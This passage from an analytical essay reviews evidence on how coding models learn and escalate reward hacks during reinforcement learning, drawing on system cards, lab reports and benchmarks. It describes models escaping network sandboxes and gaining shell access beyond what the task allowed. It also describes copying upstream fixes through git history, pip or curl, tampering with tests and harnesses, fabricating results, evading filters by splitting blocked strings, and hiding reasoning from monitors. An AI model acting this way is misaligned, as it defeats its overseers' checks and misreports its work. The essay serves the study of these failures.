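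Anthropic describes the trained model as strongly motivated to achieve high scores. This sounds closer to the general drive that Yudelson and Ivanov looked for in their models and mostly failed to find. Their tasks were nearly all software engineering, while Anthropic's 80 environments came from real training runs and may have been more varied. If the model did acquire such a drive, the drive could have grown gradually and still produced sudden hacks, as could the willingness to cheat that GPT-OSS may have learned on easy tasks.

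### From one Claude model to the next

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on tests and training, with each new model. The hacks in these cards seem to have become more elaborate over time. Liu and Hu use special-casing as their simplest example of reward hacking. By contrast, in the most notable hack in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model sometimes got around the network restrictions in its training environment to reach the internet and downloaded data that let it skip the work.

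The model attempted this in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent of episodes. In about 0.2 percent of episodes, it gained more access than the task was meant to allow after something had blocked it. For example, it reached a command shell from an interface meant for mouse and keyboard, or hid commands in the arguments of another tool.

These reports don't show one hack developing into another, because a new model's training does not continue from the old model's. Mythos Preview went through its own pretraining, so its habits did not develop through further reinforcement learning on Sonnet 3.7's network. A hack could still pass from one model to the next as text in the training data, which the new model would then recall. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on public web pages and on synthetic data from other models, among other sources. Either of these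 could contain a description or an example of an earlier model's hack, much as o4-mini's solutions to the *Countdown-Code* puzzles contained edited tests.

Monitoring also improved between model generations. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise and rate several hundred thousand training transcripts. A hack that succeeds once in 10,000 episodes should appear a few dozen times in that sample, whereas a review of 2,000 transcripts would have had less than a one in five chance of containing it. Some of the apparent escalation between system cards may therefore come from more thorough monitoring.

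Although Mythos Preview had a more elaborate hack, it hacked slightly less often than every earlier Claude model on at least one test, a set of coding tasks that no model can complete honestly. We might expect this if developers are getting better at removing common hacks while more capable models can carry out difficult ones.

The published rates for the Mythos Preview run are averages over much of training. An average of 0.01 percent could come from successes spread steadily over that period or from a short burst that engineers stopped. About four attempts failed for every one that succeeded, and knowing when the failures happened would be very useful. If they came first and earned no reward, then reward for these attempts began abruptly with the first success.

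### Agents that looked up the answer

The best material for comparing companies comes from tasks in which an agent repairs bugs in real open-source projects. Developers usually create such a task by returning a project to its state before a known fix, and they check the agent's work with the tests that came with the fix. Because the fix is public, the agent may be able to find and copy it.

*MiMo-V2.6* is one of five reports on agents that did this. Alibaba's Qwen team published two of the others, the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* and a later paper, *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The remaining two, which describe similar behaviour, are *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, and *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft and several universities.

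The simplest way to find a fix is to read the project's version history. Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code, stores old and new versions together, so a carelessly prepared copy of a project may still contain the fix. An agent with network access can also download the current source from GitHub, or install a newer release with `pip`, Python's package installer, and read the repaired code there. In the training environments of Zhang and colleagues, agents recovered the missing code from leftover build folders, package archives and caches already on the machine.

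He and colleagues used a dataset of working projects with bugs inserted, so the original source code is the answer. Their agent found it in four ways: searching the Git history, downloading files with `wget` or `curl`, fetching the package with `pip`, and using Python's networking libraries. In response, they hid the Git folder, disabled Git commands, and blocked all network connections except to approved services. The paper describes these safeguards together and gives no dates or rates for the four methods, so it doesn't show whether the agent moved to a new method each time one was blocked.

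| Report | How agents got existing code | What is known about the order |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Reconnecting the project to GitHub, cloning it again, downloading files | New routes appeared in later stages, after engineers had closed an older one as a precaution |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Searching version history, fetching patches, looking up fixes online | The routes coexisted in one set of rollouts, along with several other hacks |
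| *MiMo-V2.6* | Installing newer releases, downloading or cloning upstream source, reading bug reports | No order, and one example rollout per route |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reading version history, copying leftover builds and cached packages | No order |
| He and colleagues | Reading version history, downloading source in three ways | No order |

Only the Qwen3-Coder-Next report describes new hacks appearing after developers blocked an old one. Earlier work had shown that agents could find future fixes by listing the whole Git history. The Qwen team therefore removed branches, tags and the stored links to GitHub. In the later stages of reinforcement learning, agents tried to restore the link with `git remote add`, or fetched the code with `git clone` or `curl`.

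If the precautions were in place from the start, the old route earned no reward in this run, so the new routes can't have developed from a habit that the run had rewarded. The sequence still looks like refinement, especially since `git remote add` reverses one of the precautions. An earlier stage of training might have taught the model to look for fixes, but the report doesn't say that it did.

The Qwen team links the new routes to the model's growing capability, which is plausible. An agent also needs these commands for honest work, such as installing packages and reading documentation, so training could make them more common without rewarding any hack. Attempts may also have become longer, giving the model more chances to try a download. In a run with the new routes blocked, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns. A similar increase without the block would have more than doubled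 the chances per attempt, even if the model was no more inclined to try a download on any given turn.

*MiMo-V2.6* gives an example of how such a hack can begin with an ordinary step. On a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, the agent reasoned that a later version had probably fixed the bug and ran `pip index versions sphinx`, which lists the available releases. Many programmers would do the same. Xiaomi classifies this as a precursor to copying the fix. Finding the release earns no reward by itself, but an agent that has often done it for honest reasons already knows part of the hack.

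### How much the shortcuts earned

*The Verification Horizon* is the only one of the five reports to give a rate for each type of shortcut. The Qwen team's automated review sorted rollouts from a model called Qwen-Turbo into seven behaviours, which can overlap. Overall, 60.0 percent of rollouts passed the tests.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
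| Searching version history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the test harness or its settings | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix online | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing the tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Crude and elaborate hacks were present at the same time, and the most common was fitting code to the tests. The data come from a single point in time, so they can't show which hacks came first, but they rule out a simple sequence in which each new hack replaces the one before it.

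The Qwen team concludes that its precautions had removed much of the benefit of the behaviours with below-average pass rates. The pass rates don't quite show that, because agents may tamper mostly when they are stuck. For example, a model might solve 80 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, averaging about 60 percent, and change the harness only on hard ones. If 41 percent of the attempts with a changed harness pass, tampering has a below-average pass rate but succeeds about four times as often as honest attempts at the same tasks. GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, so it would reinforce the tampering. Settling this would require pass rates broken down by task.

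Retrieving the fix raised Qwen-Turbo's pass rate from 60 to 72 percent. Copying was associated with a much larger advantage in the training environments of Zhang and colleagues, whose CodeWorld tasks require an agent to build a whole feature. In one early run, 12.3 percent of all rollouts on these tasks copied existing code, compared with 42.8 percent of the rollouts that earned a reward. A rollout that copied was therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't.

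The difficulty of the honest task probably explains much of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues screened the CodeWorld tasks with eight attempts each, more than four fifths of the tasks were never solved. Other studies of scarce honest reward, such as Wong and colleagues' work on easy and hard problem sets, suggest that copying would spread quickly in such a setting. However, the 5.3 figure also combines different tasks, and agents could copy only where something had been left behind.

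The Qwen team also trained Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor that reads each rollout and penalises suspicious behaviour, citing Baker and colleagues (2025) for the approach. Without the monitor, 28.6 percent of attempts on three benchmarks passed after using a shortcut, compared with 0.6 percent with it. The share that passed without a detected shortcut was 40.2 percent without the monitor and 60.5 percent with it. In the unmonitored run, this clean pass rate fell sharply late in training, even when the ordinary pass rate stayed high. Shortcuts therefore made up a growing share of the successes, but a combined rate can't show whether the shortcuts themselves changed.

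The clearest hint of gradual change in these reports comes from Xiaomi, which compared models trained with and without a grader that examines the quality of passing solutions. Without the grader, the models increasingly added code for situations that might never arise, suppressed error messages, relaxed input checks, and changed settings to suit the evaluation. Each of these behaviors is milder than copying and could make a solution slightly more likely to pass while leaving most of it legitimate.

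A model might move from honest work to a hack in steps. It might first catch one error that the task didn't mention, which is defensible, then catch every error, which hides real failures, and then add a setting that applies only during evaluation, which is close to tampering with the harness. Xiaomi says that these habits became more common under pressure to pass tests, but doesn't say in what order. If the milder forms became common first and each later form passed more often, that would be better evidence for refinement than any of the copied fixes.

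### How patching can look like escalation

Engineers who keep closing loopholes can produce a sequence of increasingly elaborate hacks, even if the model never builds one hack from another. Suppose a model can get the published fix in three ways. Before training, it reads the version history in 1 percent of rollouts, downloads a file in 0.1 percent, and installs a newer release to read its source in 0.01 percent. All three methods always work, and the tasks are too hard to solve honestly.

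If reading the history becomes common after about 20 steps, the one-logit model without normalisation predicts that downloading will become common after about 200 steps and installing a newer release after about 2,000.

If the engineers leave all three routes open, they will probably see only the first become common, because the other routes have almost no advantage once nearly every rollout earns full reward by reading the history. If they close each route soon after it becomes common, they will see the second around step 200 and the third around step 2,000. The model could use all three routes from the beginning, and none of them developed from another, but the log would look as if the model became more cunning each time someone stopped it.

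Hacks will tend to appear in order from simple to elaborate, because those with fewer parts are usually more common at the start of training. Engineers also notice common hacks first, so their patches remove the simple ones and leave the elaborate ones. When developers close the easiest route before training, as with Qwen3-Coder-Next, the first successful hack anyone sees will be less obvious and will probably appear later.

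Xiaomi's preparations nearly demonstrate this without any training. Before the main run, a separate agent searched the environments for exploits, guided by examples from earlier experiments. The engineers fixed the weaknesses it found and ran it again, repeating this until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. Later rounds kept turning up more exploits, including many that the engineers had not seen during training. *MiMo-V2.6* describes no training of this agent between rounds, so the agent seems to have made its later discoveries by searching again after the easier exploits had been closed, though a list of them by date would look like escalation.

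Patching a hack can also lead the agent to refine it if the underlying method still works. The Qwen team couldn't switch off the network, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. Instead, the team blocked any command that contained both a code repository link and a word such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

As described, this rule wouldn't stop an agent from installing a newer release with `pip`. An agent might also get past it by assembling the link from two pieces, as Kimi K2.5 did with a forbidden word in one of Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks. That would be a small change to a hack that had worked before, and training would reward it. The Qwen team inspected rollouts by hand and reports that the rule effectively eliminated hacking, so agents don't seem to have used such workarounds often, if at all.

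A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by sampling the model from before training, with the easy routes closed. If that model already occasionally installs newer releases to look for fixes, patching is enough to explain why the hack appeared late. If it never does so in a very large sample, but the model starts to during training, soon after downloads have become common and then stopped working, the model more likely adapted the old hack.

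### What the reports leave out

None of these reports identifies the first rollout in which a hack worked, describes the failed attempts before it, or tracks each type of hack from step to step. Xiaomi does plot the total share of rollouts confirmed as hacks throughout its final run, and it stayed below 2 percent. With 25,000 rollouts per step, that still allows up to about 500 hacks per step, enough for a new method to appear. But the grader gave confirmed hacks no reward, so the plot shows how well the safeguards worked more than how a hack would have developed without them.

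These figures also depend on the detector. In *The Verification Horizon*, the monitor that penalises shortcuts during training also determines which successes count as clean. An agent that gets the fix through a shortcut the monitor doesn't detect keeps its reward and is counted as a clean success. The Qwen team tries to prevent this by having another agent review rollouts after each training interval and add recurring new patterns to the monitor's list. A dated copy of that list would be useful, although each date would show when the reviewer noticed a method, which could be long after the model first used it.

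Rollbacks also remove evidence. The three days of training that Anthropic undid left no trace in the final weights of Mythos Preview, so nobody can study them by testing the finished model. Zhang and colleagues give a fuller record of their run. On their office tasks, a lenient grader gave one rollout full reward even though the system had rejected 90 of its tool calls as malformed, and two steps later every rollout on these tasks contained such errors. After this collapse at step 97, the researchers resumed from step 70 with a penalty for each error. Training collapsed again at steps 146 and 187, and each time they resumed from an earlier checkpoint with stricter limits. Their plot includes the failed branches. Without them, the run would look fairly smooth, and readers couldn't tell that the rules had changed three times.

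The models' written reasoning is not a fully reliable record of their thinking. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on this reasoning in some runs, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. In a small number of Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic also found signs in the model's internal activity that it was considering how a grader would score its work, although it had written nothing about this. A model may therefore know about a flaw in the grading before it mentions the grader in its reasoning.

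Companies also have a stake in how their reports make them look. Anthropic argues that its work on monitoring prevented more dangerous behaviour, and the run on 80 environments supports that argument. The Qwen team and Xiaomi describe safeguards that worked. Companies are less likely to report hacks that they never noticed or couldn't fix. Anthropic admits that it caught Sonnet 3.7's hacking late and that its reviewers dismissed valid warnings. These admissions are easier to believe because they don't flatter the company.

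Outside researchers could collect some of the missing evidence. He et al. have released the training scripts for their 9-billion-parameter agent, which they trained on about 6,000 tasks. Researchers could repeat the run without the two safeguards, save every rollout, and record when the agent first tried each of the four routes and when each first worked.

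## What the hacks of finished models say about their training

Companies release models without their training logs, so outside researchers can usually test only the finished model. A hack they find is indirect evidence about training, because it could have arisen in three ways. Training may have rewarded that exact hack. It may have rewarded only the parts, such as searching a repository and copying code, which the model then combined. Or the model may have worked out the hack while attempting the task, using general knowledge and whatever it found on the machine.

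### Searching for a fix that isn't there

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested what coding models do when they can't access the published fix. Eight recent models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, tried each of 20 tasks three times. The tasks came from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed later changes from each repository and blocked the network. The models could read files but not edit them.

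Nearly every model looked for the fix anyway. Gui sorts the searches into three tiers of severity. In the lowest tier, a model looks for newer versions of the code through ordinary Git commands or on the project's website. In the middle tier, it reads Git's internal storage, which can contain versions that no branch points to. In the highest tier, it searches the machine outside the repository for a newer copy of the source or the hidden tests, or probes the limits of its sandbox. Gui doesn't count routine browsing of the history or writing a fix from memory.

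No model searched on two of the easiest tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label. More models tended to search on harder tasks, although with 20 tasks this is only a rough trend. Gui also measures difficulty by how much the reward varied between attempts, which can't distinguish a task that models always solve from one they always fail.

The models differed a lot: both MiniMax models searched on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while Gui flagged Kimi K2.7 Code on only one, for inspecting installed packages. Gui flagged Claude Opus 4.8 only once in the whole study, for doing the same thing on the same task. Gui accepts that inspecting packages was ordinary engineering there, since the task was to repair a build system. Some of the other flagged searches may be equally legitimate, such as package searches on a task about the Linux kernel's package dependencies.

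Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the habit that users reported in earlier ones. But Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding company Cursor, reports that Opus 4.8 often retrieved existing fixes when it had access to the web and the repository's later history. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real projects, it did this in 63 percent of its successful runs at the highest effort setting. The two tests differ in their tasks, prompts and access, and Jain notes that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts. If a model doesn't take the shortcut in one test, that is therefore weak evidence that it never learned it.

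### Escalation within one attempt

Gui describes the models as escalating through the tiers once honest work stalls. This escalation happens within a single attempt, while the model's weights stay fixed. A model can escalate this way even if it did not progress from one common hack to the next during training.

Even within an attempt, models don't always move through the tiers in order. Gui prints excerpts from two runs. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was fixing a bug in a Linux network driver and first searched the wider file system for another copy of the kernel source. It then looked for newer commits, examined Git's storage, tried the network and returned to the file system. In the other, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that a fix existed, tried to download it, looked for newer branches, and then worked out its own fix from the code. On one LLVM task, two models searched the whole file system with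 no recorded search of Git. The tiers rank searches by how far they go beyond an engineer's normal reach, and they don't reliably show which search came first. Gui has released the transcripts, so someone could record when each tier first appears in each run.

An older experiment gives clearer evidence that a model can reach a new hack step by step without any training. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI models tasks that they could pass only by cheating. After each low-scoring attempt, the researchers showed the model its reward, asked it to reflect, and let it try again with its earlier attempts still in view. One hack was to edit a checklist to make it look as if the model had completed research tasks. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did in 2 percent of the sequences with reflection. Among the more capable models,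 the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97 percent.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, task by task, on successful attempts from such sequences, leaving out the failures that came before the attempt that reached the reward threshold. In two of three repeats, the resulting model edited its own reward function in rare cases. Models trained on single attempts with the same budget of generated text never did so. The experiments were small, but they show how a hack that a model reached in steps can enter training without those steps, so that it looks like a jump to someone who reads only the training examples.

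GRPO, by contrast, reinforces the whole successful rollout, including any failed tries within it. A coding agent that finds a fix with the third method it tries could therefore learn to search in general, as well as to use that method.

### A learned shortcut or fresh reasoning

Gui argues that the searching is a shortcut models learned in training environments that leaked the answer, not a sign of intelligence. Some evidence supports this. Agents retrieved existing fixes during training, as He and colleagues and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describe. Models from different companies also use similar sequences of commands, and they search even where searching never works.

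Alternatively, a capable model may work the idea out afresh, which would fit most of the same evidence. Git offers only a few ways to look for missing history, so any model that can use Git would run similar commands. A search takes a few seconds, so it can be worth trying even when it will probably fail. DeepSeek's reasoning in the network driver task reads partly like fresh inference. The model reasoned that people who build benchmarks often copy a repository at an old commit and might leave the fix behind. It could also have recalled this, since NIST mentions that users had discovered agents finding future code in the Git history of another benchmark.

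Jain describes a case that looks more like inference from evidence. An agent tried to reproduce a reported bug in the program jq using the copy installed on the machine. The bug didn't appear because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Capability alone doesn't explain how much models search, so training must matter too. Blocking access to the web and the later history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by less than one point and Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points, which is consistent with more capable models searching more. But Jain found no such growth among GPT models, and Rogero found mixed results across several benchmarks on whether more capable models hack more often. Training may suppress hacks in some models as well as teach them to others.

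Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested how persistent the behaviour is in *Shortcutting the Fix*. They ran three open models on 413 tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, after removing later versions from the repositories. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the models attempted a shortcut in 61 to 90 percent of runs with network access and 59 to 91 percent without it. These figures include writing code from memory, which Gui leaves out. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3-Flash attempted a shortcut in 57 percent of runs without network access, but none of those attempts succeeded.

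These attempts look like a habit, but they fell to between 9 and 14 percent on the first benchmark and between 1 and 10 percent on the second when the researchers added an instruction to build an original solution from the repository provided. The models could evidently do without the shortcut. The drop doesn't settle where the shortcut came from, though. If the training prompts contained no such instruction, a learned habit might apply only when the instruction is missing. Instructions also don't always work. In figures from METR that Rogero reproduces, the hacking rate was 95 percent when the prompt asked the model to use only the methods the designer likely intended, compared with 80 percent under the original prompt.

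A better test would replace Git with an invented version-control system that has its own hidden storage, and give the models its manual. A model that had learned a routine for Git should search the new system less often than it searches Git, while one that reasons about how people build benchmarks should search it about as often as Git.

### Models before and after reinforcement learning

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that it is impossible to isolate the effect of reward in finished frontier models because companies rarely publish their full training recipes. They found that GPT-5-mini, in a text version of a simple boat race, ended up stepping back and forth between two squares to collect reward. The model had no training on that game, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell which earlier rewards contributed to this behavior.

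Open models allow a closer comparison. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of models. Developers had made the second model in each pair by training the first to reason. Most of the eight settings used were unrelated to coding. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a programming problem came with one wrong test.

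The second model exploited flaws more often than the first in every pair: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3 32B. The relative increases ranged from 32 to 170 percent. On average, exploitation rose by 43 percent in the settings without coding and 301 percent in those with coding. All these models had trained on maths and coding problems, so we would expect a larger rise in coding if training had rewarded similar hacks.

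The comparison doesn't isolate those rewards, though. Some of the earlier models struggled with the harder settings and couldn't have completed the hack. The OLMo pair is the most informative because its first model had already learned to reason by imitating examples. That pair also had the smallest increase, at 32 percent, so some of the rise in the other pairs may come from learning to reason at length. But the OLMo examples came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the first OLMo model could have learned hacks from them along with the reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of rewarded exploits from that of a general reasoning style.

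If models worked out their hacks during the attempt, more time to reason should produce more hacks. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort hacked more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models hacked at least as much with no reasoning as at any other setting. Some hacks therefore seem to need very little deliberation, which fits a learned habit better than a hack worked out during the attempt.

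When the researchers also told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, hacking fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already hacked little. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but hacking fell much less on the programming problems. In the three settings with an impossible task, an option to give up greatly reduced hacking by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but it had no effect on the other models or slightly increased their hacking. So pressure to submit something explains part of the hacking in some models.

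*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares 13 models on tasks, such as searching logs and building data pipelines, that can be solved honestly but also offer shortcuts. It divides related models by how central reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have been in their training.

| Developer | Less central | More central |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 0.6% | R1-Zero: 13.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 0.9% | o1: 6.8%; o3-mini: 7.1%; o4-mini: 8.4%; o3: 11.8% |
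| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 4.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 3.9% |

The difference goes in the same direction for all four developers, but the table doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning each model had. In the Anthropic pair, 3.7 Sonnet is the older model, and the newer one may simply have had better safeguards. Only the DeepSeek pair is documented as sharing a starting point. DeepSeek gave V3 mainly supervised fine-tuning and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning, but it also lacked V3's fine-tuning, which could have taught it to respect the intent of a task. R1-Zero hacked about 23 times as often as V3, while Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that R1 hacked only 56 percent more than V3 on their own tasks.

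### Longer and harder tasks

Thaman also linked tasks into chains in which each step needs the result of the one before. Hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, rose sharply at five, and then levelled off. The most common hack in the chains was to fabricate an intermediate result instead of doing the work. Thaman attributes the sharp rise to the fifth step, which is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so one extra hack would raise its rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

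If the rise is real, behaviour can jump without a jump in training, since the weights are the same at four steps and at five and only the task has changed. Harder tasks can also increase hacking in a finished model. When Thaman made the honest work harder but left the loopholes unchanged, all 13 models hacked more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from zero to 1.8 percent, though that increase is too small to be reliable by itself. A developer who tests successive models on steadily harder tasks could mistake the effect of difficulty for a change in the models.

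Some of the transcripts show the model working out a hack during the attempt. On one task, R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the program that would check its submission, noticed that the program never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with plausible, invented scores. Training could have rewarded each of these steps separately, in other tasks, or it could have rewarded the whole sequence, and the transcript would look the same in both cases.

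### The order in which a model learned its hacks

The final weights determine how likely each hack is, and models with very different histories can end up with the same probabilities. For example, a test of ceselder's checkpoint from step 92 would find only the hack that removes the failure message, and would not show that changing the tests had once been more common. Later safety training can also remove a crude hack and leave a rarer, more elaborate one that seems to have no predecessor.

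The order in which a model tries hacks within a transcript is also a poor record of the order in which it learned them. A model will usually start with the method that is most probable in that situation. Suppose training rewarded searching the whole file system early on, and searching Git's history later and more often. The finished model would probably search the history first and turn to the file system if that failed. Its transcript would then show the two methods in the reverse of the order in which it learned them.

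Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether exploitation grows smoothly over training or rises quickly at certain points. Running their settings on checkpoints saved during a run would show which. To learn the order in which the hacks emerged as well, researchers would have to record which exploit each checkpoint used.
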